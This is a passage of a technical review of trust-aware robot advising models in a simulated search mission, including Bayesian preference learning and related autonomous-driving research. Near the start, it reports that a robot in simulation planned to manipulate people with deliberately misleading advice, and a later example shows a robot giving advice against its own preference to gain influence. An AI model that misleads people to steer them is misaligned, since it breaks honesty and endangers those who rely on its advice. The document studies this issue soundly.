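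The second model gives the robot an incentive to mislead. At a trust of 0.2, the person does the opposite of the advice 80% of the time, so a robot that wants them to wear the gear should advise them to leave it off. If that advice turns out to be bad, trust falls further and the person becomes more likely to do the opposite next time. In the simulations, the robot planned this kind of manipulation. Guo and colleagues corrected it by adding a bonus for gaining trust, which starts large and shrinks over the mission. The 2022 study used the reverse-psychology model and the same kind of bonus.

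Bhat and colleagues later replaced this with the bounded rationality disuse model. The person follows the advice outright with probability $t$. Otherwise they make their own noisy-rational choice, which may happen to agree with the advice. If $q$ is the probability that they would choose the recommended action on their own, then

$$P(\text{accept}) = t+(1-t)q, \qquad P(\text{reject}) = (1-t)(1-q).$$

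Suppose a person has a health weight of 0.7, a trust of 0.6 and a rationality coefficient of 1, and the chance of a threat at a site is 0.5. Without advice, they would send the armoured robot 62% of the time. If the robot recommends sending it, the probability rises to $0.6+0.4\times0.62$, or 85%. If the robot recommends going in without it, the probability falls to $0.4\times0.62$, or 25%. The gap between these two probabilities is 60 percentage points, which equals the person's trust, and this equality holds for any weights and any site.

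Recommending an action therefore never makes the person less likely to choose it, so reverse psychology no longer works. In their 2023 paper on adapting to preferences, Bhat and colleagues write that the new model makes the trust bonus unnecessary, as long as the robot's reward weights match the person's.

Other work supports the general link between trust and reliance. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) uses a different model, in which trust is a hidden state inferred from behaviour, and reports that people were more likely to let a delivery robot work on its own when their trust was high. But the assumption that the probability of following advice outright equals $t$ is much more specific. It implies that a person with a trust of 0.6 would, at least 60% of the time, follow even terrible advice, such as advice to walk unprotected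 into a building where a gunman is almost certainly waiting.

A robot can also plan around a person's responses without modelling trust. In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) use the probability that a person follows advice, which they call the adherence level. Their system can withhold advice, whereas the robot in the search mission has to recommend something at every site.

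### Planning over several sites

The robot plans by value iteration, a method that works backwards from the end of the mission. At the last site, $N$, it picks the recommendation with the highest expected reward. At each earlier site $i$, it adds the expected reward at that site to the value of the trust it will probably have afterwards:

$$Q_i(s,a)=E[R_i(a)]+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{i+1}(s'), \qquad V_i(s)=\max_a Q_i(s,a).$$

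Here $s$ is the current state of trust, given by $\alpha$ and $\beta$, $a$ is the recommendation, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The expected reward $E[R_i(a)]$ uses the weights the robot optimises and accounts for the chance that the person rejects the advice.

A two-site example shows how this can change the advice. The chance of a threat is 0.3 at the first site and 0.6 at the second. The robot's health weight is 0.8, and it knows the person's is 0.6. Trust starts at 0.6, with $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=2$, and the steps are 2 for a success and 5 for a failure. The example uses the simulation's penalties, a rationality coefficient of 1 and no discounting.

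At the second site, the advising robot strongly prefers sending the armoured robot (−2, compared with −4.8 without it). The person would send it only 40% of the time on their own, so the advising robot benefits from having their trust. At the first site, it prefers sending the armoured robot only slightly (−2, compared with −2.4). But there is a 70% chance that the building is empty, in which case recommending the armoured robot lowers the person's trust.

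| Recommendation at the first site | Reward at the first site | Trust afterwards | Reward at the second site | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the armoured robot | −2.14 | 0.42 | −2.97 | −5.11 |
| Go in without it | −2.38 | 0.59 | −2.69 | −5.07 |

All the figures are expected values. The robot does slightly better by recommending that the person go in unprotected at the first site, against its own preference there, because this gives it more influence at the second. If the person's health weight were also 0.8, they would nearly always choose the armoured robot at the second site anyway. Trust would then matter much less, and the robot would recommend the armoured robot at both sites. The claim about the trust bonus therefore depends on matching weights, since a robot that knows the person's weights but optimises different ones can still have a reason to choose its advice to gain trust.

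### Learning from acceptances and rejections

To estimate the person's weights, the robot applies Bayesian IRL with the trust-behaviour model as the likelihood. If $b(w)$ is its current probability for a health weight $w$, the update after each response is

$$b_{\text{new}}(w)\propto\begin{cases}\big(t+(1-t)q_w\big)\,b(w) & \text{if the person accepts,}\\ (1-t)(1-q_w)\,b(w) & \text{if the person rejects.}\end{cases}$$

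Here $q_w$ is the probability that a person with health weight $w$ would choose the recommended action on their own. The robot uses the mean of the updated distribution as its estimate.

Suppose the candidates are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, all equally likely, so the mean is 0.6. The chance of a threat is 0.5, the person's trust is 0.6, and the rationality coefficient is 1. The person sends in the armoured robot. The robot should draw different conclusions from this choice depending on what it had recommended.

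| Candidate health weight | Chance of sending the armoured robot without advice | Probability if they sent it against advice | Probability if they sent it on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 19.6% |
| 0.5 | 7.6% | 4.5% | 20.5% |
| 0.7 | 62.2% | 37.2% | 27.7% |
| 0.9 | 97.1% | 58.0% | 32.2% |

The mean rises from 0.60 to 0.81 if the person sent the armoured robot against advice, but only to 0.64 if they sent it on advice. It would take six such acceptances in a row, with trust unchanged, to move the mean as far as the single rejection does. If the person instead went in unprotected, the mean falls to 0.45 if they did so against advice and to 0.56 if they did so on advice.

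The difference arises because trust cancels out after a rejection but not after an acceptance. After a rejection, the robot multiplies every candidate's probability by $(1-t)$, and this factor disappears when it rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The mean therefore rises to 0.81 whether the person's trust is 0.1 or 0.9. After an acceptance, the robot adds $t$ to every candidate's likelihood, which makes the candidates harder to tell apart. If the person sends the armoured robot on advice, the mean rises to 0.70 at a trust of 0.3, but only to 0.61 at a trust of 0.9, and it doesn't change at a trust of 1. These results are derived from the published equations, not measured in an experiment.

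A rejection is therefore safer evidence than an acceptance when the robot is unsure how much the person trusts it. An error in $t$ changes what the robot learns about the weights from an acceptance, but not from a rejection. If the robot overestimates trust, it attributes too many acceptances to trust and learns too little from them.

However, rejections become rarer as trust grows. If the robot advises going in unprotected at this site, a person with a health weight of 0.7 rejects the advice 25% of the time at a trust of 0.6, but only 6% of the time at a trust of 0.9. A robot with a very trusting teammate therefore sees mostly acceptances, which reveal little about the person's weights, so it learns them slowly.

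How much a rejection changes the robot's estimate also depends on the site. If the person refuses the armoured robot when the chance of a threat is 0.9, the mean falls to 0.38. If they refuse it when the chance is 0.1, the mean falls only to 0.56, because most of the candidate weights would lead to a refusal there.

The robot learns about the weights only through $q_w$, so what it can learn depends heavily on the choice of trust-behaviour model. Under the reverse-psychology rule in the 2022 study, a person accepts with probability $t$ and rejects with probability $1-t$ whatever their weights are, so the robot could learn nothing about the weights from either response. If a real person sometimes does the opposite of the advice out of irritation, a robot with the newer model will mistake the irritation for a preference.

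### What the model leaves out

Bhat and colleagues write that the method extends to more than two features, but keeping a distribution over each weight then takes more computation.

Adding more actions is harder because the success rule compares the recommendation with a single alternative, although the noisy-rational formula can cover any number of options. With five options, it isn't clear whether a successful recommendation has to be the best of all five, better than what the person would have chosen, or just good enough. Bhat and colleagues point out that people often settle for an acceptable option rather than look for the best one. They consider extending the trust model to more actions an open problem.

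Like other forms of Bayesian IRL, the update also assumes that the person's weights stay fixed. But a searcher might become more cautious after several injuries, or start to hurry as time runs out. The robot's estimate would then fall between the old weights and the new ones, and each new choice would change it less as evidence accumulated.

### When both partners act at once

In the search mission, the person hears the advice and then decides. But when a person and a robot do physical work together, they often act at the same time, and what the person does depends on what they expect the robot to do. *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2023) studies a team that clears objects from a shared workspace. A heavy object moves only if both partners choose it. A person who reaches for one probably expects the robot to help, so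 the robot can learn something from that expectation.

The team's reward is the sum of a task reward and two individual rewards, one for the robot's actions and one for the person's. The individual rewards represent which parts of the work suit each partner. For example, someone unloading a dishwasher may prefer to handle the glasses because they don't trust the robot with them. Both partners know the task reward and the robot's individual reward, but only the person knows their own.

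The robot's algorithm, called the Bayesian Learner, assumes that the person is optimistic and expects the robot to make the best possible matching move. For each candidate $\theta$ for the person's individual reward, it calculates the best-case reward of the person's action $a^h$:

$$r_{bc}(s,a^h\mid\theta)=\max_{a^r}\sum_{s'}R_\theta(s,a^h,a^r,s')\,T(s'\mid s,a^h,a^r),$$

where $a^r$ is the robot's action, $R_\theta$ is the team's total reward, and $T$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

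1. Observe the person's action and compute the best-case reward of every action they could have taken, under each candidate.
2. Give a candidate a score of 0.9 if the person's action had the highest best-case reward under it, and 0.1 if another action was better.
3. Multiply each candidate's probability by $\exp(\beta\times\text{score})$, where $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
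4. Use the same scores to predict how likely each of the person's next actions is under each candidate.
5. Use value iteration to estimate the future team reward for each pair of actions, choose the robot action that does best on average over the predictions, and act.

Suppose a heavy crate and a light vase are left to clear. Clearing either object earns the team 2 points, each step subtracts 1, and the robot's individual reward for moving the crate is 3. Under candidate A, the person's individual reward is 5 for the crate and 2 for the vase. Under candidate B, it is 2 for the crate and 8 for the vase.

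If the person reaches for the crate, the robot's best response is to help, and the team earns 9 under candidate A and 6 under candidate B. If the person takes the vase, the robot's best response is to wait, because it can't lift the crate alone, and the team earns 3 under A and 9 under B. So the crate is the better choice under A and the vase is better under B. When the person reaches for the crate, A gets a score of 0.9 and B gets 0.1. With a rationality coefficient of 1 and equal starting probabilities, the probability of A rises from 50% to 69%.

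The score depends only on which action is best, not on how much better it is. Zhao and colleagues explain this with an example in which the same action is best under two candidate sets of reward weights, by 2 points under one and 1 point under the other. A person who maximises reward would take that action in either case, so seeing them take it shouldn't favour either candidate. With this simplification, the robot can't treat a choice that requires a large sacrifice as stronger evidence than one that requires a small sacrifice, whereas in the search mission it can.

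The algorithm depends on the assumption that the person is optimistic about the robot. Zhao and colleagues tested it with simulated partners, some of whom did not fit this assumption. The Bayesian Learner reached the best possible performance in later rounds with perfectly rational partners, whether they were optimistic or treated every robot action as equally likely. But an algorithm designed for teaching partners did better when partners chose their actions to teach the robot. The model also represents only people's preferences about their own actions, not the robot's.

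The robot's own actions can also limit what it learns. If three bowls and a cup are left in the dishwasher and the robot takes the cup, the person has to take a bowl, so the robot learns nothing about which they prefer. If it takes a bowl first, the person can choose between a bowl and the cup. Zhao and colleagues built a second version of the algorithm that adds a bonus for moves that leave the person with a more informative choice.

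## What goes wrong when the robot assumes that the person's weights are its own?

To predict how a person will respond to advice, the robot needs a value for the person's health weight, and the non-learner uses its own. Bhat and colleagues list four calculations in which it uses its own weight this way: predicting what the person will choose, scoring whether a recommendation succeeded, updating its estimate of the person's trust, and planning what to recommend next. Later calculations use the results of earlier ones, so a wrong weight does more damage than a single bad prediction would.

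### One site, two health weights

Suppose the robot's health weight is 0.5, the person's is 0.8, and the drone reports a threat chance of 0.6. As in the simulation, the penalty is 10 for an injury and 10 for a deployment. The rationality coefficient is 1. The person's trust is 0.6, with $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=2$, and the steps are 2 for a success and 5 for a failure.

By the robot's weights, going in unprotected is better (−3, compared with −5 for sending the armoured robot), so it recommends that. By the person's weights, sending the armoured robot is better (−2, compared with −4.8). The non-learner doesn't take this into account:

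| | What the non-learner calculates | What the model gives for this person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sending the armoured robot if the person ignores the advice | 12% | 94% |
| Chance of rejecting the advice | 5% | 38% |
| Score for the advice if there is a gunman inside | Success (a tie) | Failure |
| Trust afterwards if there is a gunman inside | 0.71 | 0.30 |

The robot expects the person to reject its advice at about one in twenty sites like this one, but the person rejects it at more than one in three.

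The scores differ only when there is a gunman. If the building is empty, going in unprotected loses no points, and both partners count the advice as a success. If there is a gunman, an injury and a deployment each lose 5 points by the robot's weights, and a tie counts as a success. By the person's weights, the injury loses 8 points and the deployment would have lost 2, so the advice was bad.

The gap widens over a long mission. If six in ten buildings contain a gunman, the person's trust settles at about 0.21. The robot never records a failure, so without other information it would predict that trust keeps climbing towards 1.

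### Why disagreement doesn't correct the error

The non-learner's prior puts all its probability on one health weight. Bayesian updating can't raise the probability of any other weight above zero, so the first weight stays at 100% after every choice, however poorly it fits what the person chose.

Even a little doubt would fix this. Suppose a robot assigns a 99% probability to a weight of 0.5 and a 1% probability to a weight of 0.8. If the person rejects the advice at three sites like the one above, the probability of 0.8 rises to 7%, then 39%, then 83%.

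Without that doubt, the robot has to explain the rejections some other way. If the person's weight really were 0.5, choosing the armoured robot here would be a mistake, and even someone with no trust at all would make it only 12% of the time. So no level of trust can explain why this person keeps rejecting the advice.

Robots that adjust other parts of the model would make different mistakes. A robot that infers trust from behaviour would lower its estimate after every rejection, even if the person's trust hadn't changed. A robot that estimates the rationality coefficient would lower that instead, and the best fit at this site would be zero. A coefficient of zero describes someone who chooses at random, but this person would choose the armoured robot 94% of the time.

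Bhat and colleagues' robot also refits its trust parameters to the person's ratings, so the error can show up in that fit. The ratings fall after every gunman, when they should rise according to the robot's own scores.

But the refit can't identify the real cause of the falling ratings. When every recorded outcome is a success, the trust model can only predict trust that rises or stays flat. Its closest match to falling ratings is a low starting level and a success step near zero, which describes a person who is hard to impress. The robot then has a better estimate of trust but still has the wrong weight. At a trust of 0.3, for example, it would expect this person to reject the advice 8% of the time, when the true figure is 66%.

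The ratings also contain evidence about the weight. A person whose trust falls after each gunman and recovers after each empty building probably cares more about health than about time. Bhat and colleagues' method doesn't use this evidence, because even their learning robots update the weight only from the person's choices.

### How the error changes the robot's plans

The non-adaptive learner chooses its advice using the same fixed weights as the non-learner, but it predicts the person's behaviour using the weights it has learned. Bhat and colleagues (2023) expected the two robots to give somewhat different advice, because the learner should estimate the person's trust and behaviour better.

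A mission with two sites shows how this can happen. The robot's health weight is again 0.5 and the person's is 0.8, and the trust parameters are the same as before. The chance of a threat is 0.9 at the first site and 0.6 at the second. Suppose the learner already knows the person's weight. The totals below are undiscounted expected rewards over both sites, calculated with the robot's own weights.

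| | Advice at the first site | Total the robot expects | Total it gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-learner | Go in without the armoured robot | −7.64 | −8.94 |
| Non-adaptive learner | Send the armoured robot | −8.62 | −8.62 |

By the robot's weights, going in unprotected is slightly better at the first site (−4.5, compared with −5). But there is almost certainly a gunman inside, so if the robot recommended this, the person would probably lose much of their trust in it. The robot needs that trust at the second site, where it wants the person to go in unprotected and the person would rather not. The learner therefore gives up the small gain at the first site.

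The non-learner doesn't account for this tradeoff. It predicts that its advice will count as a success whatever is inside, and that the person will enter the second site unprotected 88% of the time even if they ignore the advice. As a result, it values trust at the second site at only about an eighth of what it is worth. The shared-reward assumption makes this robot do worse by its own reward function, so even a designer who doesn't want the robot to adopt the person's weights has a reason to have it learn them.

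### When different weights cost trust

Bhat and colleagues' 2024 simulations covered many combinations of human and robot weights. The simulated people had trust parameters that the researchers had estimated from participants in an earlier study. Each mission had a fixed probability of a gunman at every site. The drone's reports clustered around 0.9 for buildings with a gunman and 0.1 for empty ones.

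The researchers found four regions of end-of-mission trust, depending on whether each partner was cautious or willing to take risks. Trust could get very low when a cautious person worked with a risk-taking robot, or the reverse. The difference between matched and mismatched pairs was larger when the probability of a gunman was 0.7 than when it was 0.3. In further simulations that varied this probability, trust rose when the weights roughly matched. When they didn't, trust stayed high in low-threat missions and fell in high-threat ones.

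The scoring rule explains part of this. In an empty building, advice to go in unprotected counts as a success even for a cautious person, so a risk-taking robot loses little trust when gunmen are rare. An overcautious robot loses trust at empty buildings as well, because its advice to send the armoured robot counts as a failure for anyone who cares about time at all. With the simulation's penalties, the rule depends only on whether a weight is above or below 0.5. So a robot with a weight of 0.6 and a person with a weight of 0.9 always give the same score to the same advice, although they'd often choose differently.

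Bhat and colleagues also compared an adaptive robot, which started from a uniform prior, with one whose health weight stayed at 0.5. For people with health weights below 0.5, the two robots ended with about the same trust, because the fixed robot's weight favors going in unprotected and these people prefer that too. For people with weights above 0.5, the fixed robot lost trust by giving risky advice, while the adaptive robot learned their preference and kept their trust. With a simulated person whose health weight was 0.7, the fixed robot lost more trust as threats became more common, and the adaptive robot kept trust much higher throughout.

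The paper defines the fixed robot by the weight it optimises, but doesn't specify whether the robot also used that weight to predict the person. The comparison therefore measures the harm from pursuing the wrong weights, but can't separate it from the harm from mispredicting the person, which is the distinctive error of a robot that doesn't learn.

Trust was low between two extremely risk-averse partners even though their weights matched, because the robot chooses advice by expected reward and the person judges it by the outcome. The size of the effect follows from the level at which trust settles for a given success rate. The table assumes, as in the examples above, that a failure moves trust parameters 2.5 times as far as a success.

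| Person's health weight | Robot's health weight | When the advice succeeds | Long-run trust, threat probability 0.3 | Long-run trust, threat probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0.5 | Always | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Above 0.5 | 0.5 | When the building is empty | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | When there is a gunman | About 0.15 | About 0.48 |

A robot with a weight of 0.95 recommends protection whenever the chance of a threat is above 0.05, as it is for most empty buildings. In a low-threat mission, most of its advice therefore looks overcautious afterwards. By this calculation, a person with a weight of 0.95 would trust the robot that shares their weight less than the one fixed at 0.5, even though they would lose far more points on average by following the fixed robot's advice (2.85 per site, compared with 0.5).

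From results like these, Bhat and colleagues suggest that fully adopting an extremely risk-averse person's weights may not be best, and that a middle ground may be worth looking for. Judging from the table, another remedy might be for the robot to explain the odds rather than change its weights, if trust falls because people judge good advice by unlucky outcomes.

These results all come from simulated people who follow the same models of trust and choice that the robot uses. They show what those models imply, but a real person might forgive cautious advice about a building that turned out to be empty.

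### Drivers who weigh each other differently

Driving researchers have tested a related assumption, that all drivers want the same thing, on records of real people. There is no reason to think that the driver in the next lane shares a self-driving car's reward function. But to plan a merge, the car needs some assumption about what that driver wants, and this one is the simplest.

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, instead estimate how much each driver cares about others. They use social value orientation, a measure from psychology that expresses the tradeoff as an angle $\varphi$. A driver's utility is

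$$g = \cos(\varphi)\, r_{\text{self}} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{\text{other}},$$

where $r_{\text{self}}$ is the driver's own reward and $r_{\text{other}}$ is the other driver's. At 0° the driver is egoistic and counts only their own reward. At 45° they are prosocial and count both equally, and at 90° they are altruistic and count only the other's. At −45° they are competitive and try to come out ahead of the other driver.

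As with the health weight, the choice depends on whether the angle exceeds a threshold. Suppose that braking to let another driver merge lowers a driver's own reward by 2 points and raises the other driver's by 5. The driver brakes if $5\sin\varphi$ is larger than $2\cos\varphi$, which is true when the angle is above about 22°. A car that assumes everyone is egoistic would never expect the driver to brake. In laboratory studies of social value orientation, about 40% of people are individualistic and about 50% prosocial, so that assumption would often be wrong.

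To estimate the angle, the car predicts the driver's path under each of several candidate angles. It rates an angle as more likely the closer the predicted path is to the one the driver takes. The rewards, which cover things like delay and comfort, come from IRL on human driving data.

Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. Their baseline model treated the other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Modelling the drivers as egoists who respond to each other reduced the baseline's squared error in predicted position by 5%. Using the best constant angle for each interaction reduced it by 18%. Updating the angle during the merge reduced it by 25%, which left about a fifth less error than the egoistic model.

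These figures support estimating the weights rather than assuming them, but the angle may not measure a lasting preference. In one merge, the driver being asked to make room looked egoistic at first, then prosocial as they dropped back, then egoistic again once the other car had merged. Merging drivers also looked more competitive than the drivers around them (p < 0.002). Both patterns could reflect the driver's position in the manoeuvre as much as their character. An angle that can change from moment to moment also has more freedom to fit the data than a fixed angle.

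*Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) points out another problem with the formula: some rewards can't be divided into one's own and the other driver's, because avoiding a collision benefits both. The measure is still used, and *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes several recent systems that rely on it, including ones for roundabouts and for intersections without traffic lights.

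Schwarting and colleagues' car uses its estimate of the other driver's angle to predict what that driver will do. It sets its own angle separately, for example to be more competitive during a merge. In this respect it resembles the non-adaptive learner.

### Inferring what other drivers want during the encounter

Social value orientation adds one number to a reward function that the car otherwise takes as known. Drivers also differ in how fast they want to go, which lane they want, and how close they are willing to get to other cars. Researchers model such drivers with a dynamic game, in which each driver repeatedly chooses actions to maximise their own reward while the others do the same. The usual prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own plan. Solving the game means computing these plans from the drivers' reward functions,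 while solving an inverse dynamic game means inferring the reward functions from observed driving.

Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2020), in *LUCIDGames*, do this while the car is driving. For each nearby driver, the system estimates a desired speed, a desired lane and an "aggressiveness" parameter, which is the size of the penalty the driver attaches to being close to other cars. It repeats these steps many times a second, about 40 with three vehicles:

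1. Draw several guesses from the current distribution over the drivers' parameters.
2. Solve the game for each guess to predict where the cars will be next.
3. Compare the predictions with where the cars actually go.
4. Shift the distribution towards the guesses that predicted better.

The researchers compared the full system with a version that kept its rough initial guess about the other drivers, which is close to what the non-learner does. In 50 simulations of each of three highway scenarios, the full system's typical prediction error started at about 4 metres. Within about a second, it was close to that of a system that knew the drivers' true objectives. The other version's error stayed high and ended about ten times as large as the full system's.

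The system learned some parameters much better than others. In 12 seconds, the error in desired speed fell by a factor of 100, but the error in aggressiveness only halved. When cars are far apart, the penalty for closeness doesn't affect how anyone drives, so the system can't infer it from their driving. Le Cleac'h and colleagues argue that this rarely matters, because the parameter affects predictions only when cars are close, which is also when the system can infer it. Schwarting and colleagues similarly found that in a simulated merge, the estimated angle was uncertain until the two cars had to negotiate, then quickly approached the true value. The argument is weaker when the first close encounter is the dangerous one, because the car then has only about a second to learn the parameter.

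For this reason, the system can also plan around its uncertainty by predicting a path for each guess and avoiding the area those paths cover. In one example, the car slows down while it is unsure whether a driver will yield, then speeds up once it infers that they will.

Le Cleac'h and colleagues assume the car can see exactly where everyone is. *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. Its method estimates the drivers' objectives together with the positions and movements the sensors missed. It looks for a combination that forms a Nash equilibrium and fits the noisy data. In simulated traffic, it recovered preferences such as desired speed more accurately than earlier methods.

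However, it returns a single best estimate of the objectives. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* that such estimates can make a car overconfident. When another car has just entered an intersection, its path so far may fit both going straight and turning left. A method that returns one answer may choose "straight", while an experienced driver would stay cautious. This is a milder form of the non-learner's problem, because the estimate at least changes with the data.

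Jain and colleagues train a neural network to produce a distribution over the other driver's possible intentions. The network can also use camera images, so a turn signal counts as evidence before the car has moved much. They report that using the distribution makes driving safer than using a single estimate, with no loss of efficiency. Their tests use simulated traffic. In the intersection tests, the network infers where the other driver is heading, not how they weigh speed against safety.

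Most of these methods allow the car to be uncertain about the other drivers' objectives, but still assume that those drivers know everyone's objectives. Le Cleac'h and colleagues make this assumption so that the car does not have to estimate the other drivers' estimates of objectives, though their simulated drivers had only noisy knowledge of each other's objectives.

*Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) simulates a case in which the assumption fails badly. Two drivers want the same lane, but each is wrong about which lane the other wants. Both drive too cautiously and block each other. An observer who assumes that the drivers understand each other may conclude that both want to stay where they are.

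Khan and colleagues' method estimates each driver's objective and what each driver thinks the other's objective is. In the lane-change test, it correctly recovered one driver's mistaken belief but only the general direction of the other driver's, because that belief no longer affected how either of them drove once the cars had separated.

The trust-behaviour model for the search mission has the same gap, because it does not separately represent what the person believes about the robot's weights. A person may wrongly assume that the robot weighs health and time as they do, and take its risky advice as a sign that the building is safe. A robot that uses the model would treat this misunderstanding as trust.

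## Does adapting to a person's weights improve trust and performance?

Bhat and colleagues ran the search mission with students at the University of Michigan to see how real people react to an adaptive robot. When the robots started with no information about the students, the students trusted an adaptive robot far more than a fixed one, but adapting made almost no difference to trust when the robots started with a good estimate. Team performance did not differ significantly in either experiment.

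### The three strategies

Bhat and colleagues define the three strategies by the health weight that goes into each of the robot's four calculations.

| Calculation | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring whether advice succeeded | Robot's fixed weight | Learned weight | Learned weight |
| Updating the trust estimate | Robot's fixed weight | Learned weight | Learned weight |
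| Predicting the person's choice | Robot's fixed weight | Learned weight | Learned weight |
| Deciding what to recommend | Robot's fixed weight | Robot's fixed weight | Learned weight |

The learned weight is the robot's current estimate, so it changes as the mission goes on.

Suppose a mission ends with the site from the previous section's first example, where the robot's weight is 0.5 and the person's is 0.8. Suppose also that both learners have inferred the person's weight by then. The non-learner and the non-adaptive learner would both recommend going in without the armoured robot, but of these two, only the non-adaptive learner would have inferred that the person prefers to use it. The adaptive learner would recommend using the armoured robot.

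Comparing the adaptive learner with the non-adaptive learner tests whether it helps for the robot to pursue the person's weight. Comparing the non-adaptive learner with the non-learner tests whether it helps to predict the person better while the robot still pursues the fixed weight.

### How the experiments worked

Each student completed three missions, one with each robot. Each mission had 40 sites, 23 of which contained a gunman, and students had 25 minutes to finish it. The researchers varied the order of the robots so that practice would not favour any of them. According to Bhat and colleagues' 2024 book chapter, the students knew that they had to protect the soldier and finish quickly, but not which strategy the robot was using.

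After every site, the students rated their trust in the robot's recommendations on a slider from 0 to 100 while the mission clock was paused. After every mission, they filled in a nine-question trust questionnaire and answered questions about their workload and their willingness to rely on the robot in future.

Scoring the team's performance was harder, because a careful mission and a fast one can both be good. The researchers asked the students before each mission to set a slider between saving health and saving time. If $\hat w$ is the stated weight on health, the score is

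$$\hat w\cdot(\%\text{ of health left}) + (1-\hat w)\cdot(\%\text{ of time left}).$$

A student who finishes with 60% of the health and 20% of the time scores 52 if their stated weight on health is 0.8, but 40 if it is 0.5. Each student worked with all three robots, so differences between students don't distort the comparison much. But a student who moves the slider between missions changes their score even if they play exactly the same way.

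The stated weight may also differ from the one the adaptive robot uses, which it infers from the student's choices. If people say they care equally about both goals but then protect the soldier at nearly every site, the robot will prioritize the soldier's safety, while the score will use the equal weights they set on the slider. None of the Michigan papers reports how closely the stated and inferred weights agreed.

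### What the students did

Bhat and colleagues first reported results from 12 engineering students, with robots that started from a uniform prior. On the questionnaire, the students trusted the adaptive learner more than the non-learner (p = 0.001) and the non-adaptive learner (p = 0.014). For the average slider rating, only the difference between the adaptive learner and the non-learner was significant (p = 0.044). The students also agreed with the adaptive learner's advice most often. The paper's conclusion mentions improved performance, but the paper contains no performance results.

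The later conference paper describes two larger experiments. In one, 24 students worked with robots that started from a uniform prior. In the other, 30 students worked with robots that started from an informed prior, which the researchers built by running the learning algorithm on data from earlier participants. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Uniform prior: non-learner | Uniform prior: non-adaptive | Uniform prior: adaptive | Informed prior: non-learner | Informed prior: non-adaptive | Informed prior: adaptive |
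|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust during the mission (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Trust after the last site (0 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Trust questionnaire (0 to 100) | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6 | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.3 |
| Choices that matched the advice, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1 to 7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
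| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 |
| Performance score | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |

With the uniform prior, the adaptive learner did better than both other robots on every measure of trust, on agreement and on intention to rely, with p-values of 0.004 or less. Average trust was 0.23 higher than with the non-learner, slightly more than the standard deviation between students (0.20). Students also found the adaptive learner less frustrating to work with and believed they had performed better. Their actual scores rose from 45.9 with the non-learner to 51.6, but the difference was not significant.

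The non-adaptive learner hardly did better than the non-learner. Predicting the students better did not gain the robot much trust while it kept recommending what its own weight favoured. Because the researchers scored performance with the students' weights, the experiment doesn't show whether those predictions helped the robot by its own standard, as they did in the previous section's two-site example.

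With the informed prior, the three robots did not differ significantly on trust, agreement, workload or performance. The only significant difference was that students intended to rely less on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner (3.70 compared with 4.34, p = 0.012). Bhat and colleagues suggest that even small changes in the adaptive learner's behaviour may have made it seem less predictable.

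That explanation is possible, but the result may also be due to chance. If the robots were equivalent and the seven measures in the table were independent, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one measure reaching p < 0.05. The overall test for intention to rely gave p = 0.031, which would not be significant after a standard correction for seven measures.

The adaptive learner's performance score in this experiment was 5.6 points below the non-learner's, whereas with the uniform prior it was 5.7 points above. Neither difference is significant, but that doesn't show that the robots in this experiment were equally good. Anyone who takes the lead as a hint that adapting helps performance should also take the deficit as a hint that it can hurt.

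### How many people is this?

The results with the uniform prior appear in three publications, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 2024 book chapter reports results from the same 24 students as the conference paper, with identical averages, so it isn't a replication.

The first 12 students may also be among the 24. This isn't clear from the papers, but all the students came from the same university and did the same missions with the same prior. According to the 2023 paper, the researchers were collecting more data because the difference between the two learners in end-of-mission trust had narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The average ages are also close, at 21.9 for the 12 and 21.4 for the 24.

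If the 12 were included, the researchers had seen the results for half the sample before they collected the rest. Adding participants after a near miss raises the risk of a false positive, although p-values below 0.001 are low enough to allow for a fair amount of added risk. In that case, the Michigan evidence would come from 54 people, only 24 of whom worked with robots that started from the uniform prior.

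### Is it the learning, or just better weights?

The results with the uniform prior don't isolate the effect of learning, because the two fixed robots had poor weights as well as no way of changing them. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that they also used the uniform distribution to set the fixed robots' weights. The mean of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 is 0.5, but the students mostly cared more about health than time.

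The conference paper calls the fixed weights the robot's own but doesn't explain how the researchers set them. The book chapter doesn't explain this for the experiment either, but its simulations use a fixed weight of 0.5, which it describes as the mean of the uniform prior. The conference paper's discussion also suggests that the fixed weights came from the prior. Bhat and colleagues propose there that the three robots behaved alike with the informed prior because a robot whose weights already match the person's has little left to adapt. This only makes sense if the informed prior also gave the fixed robots better weights.

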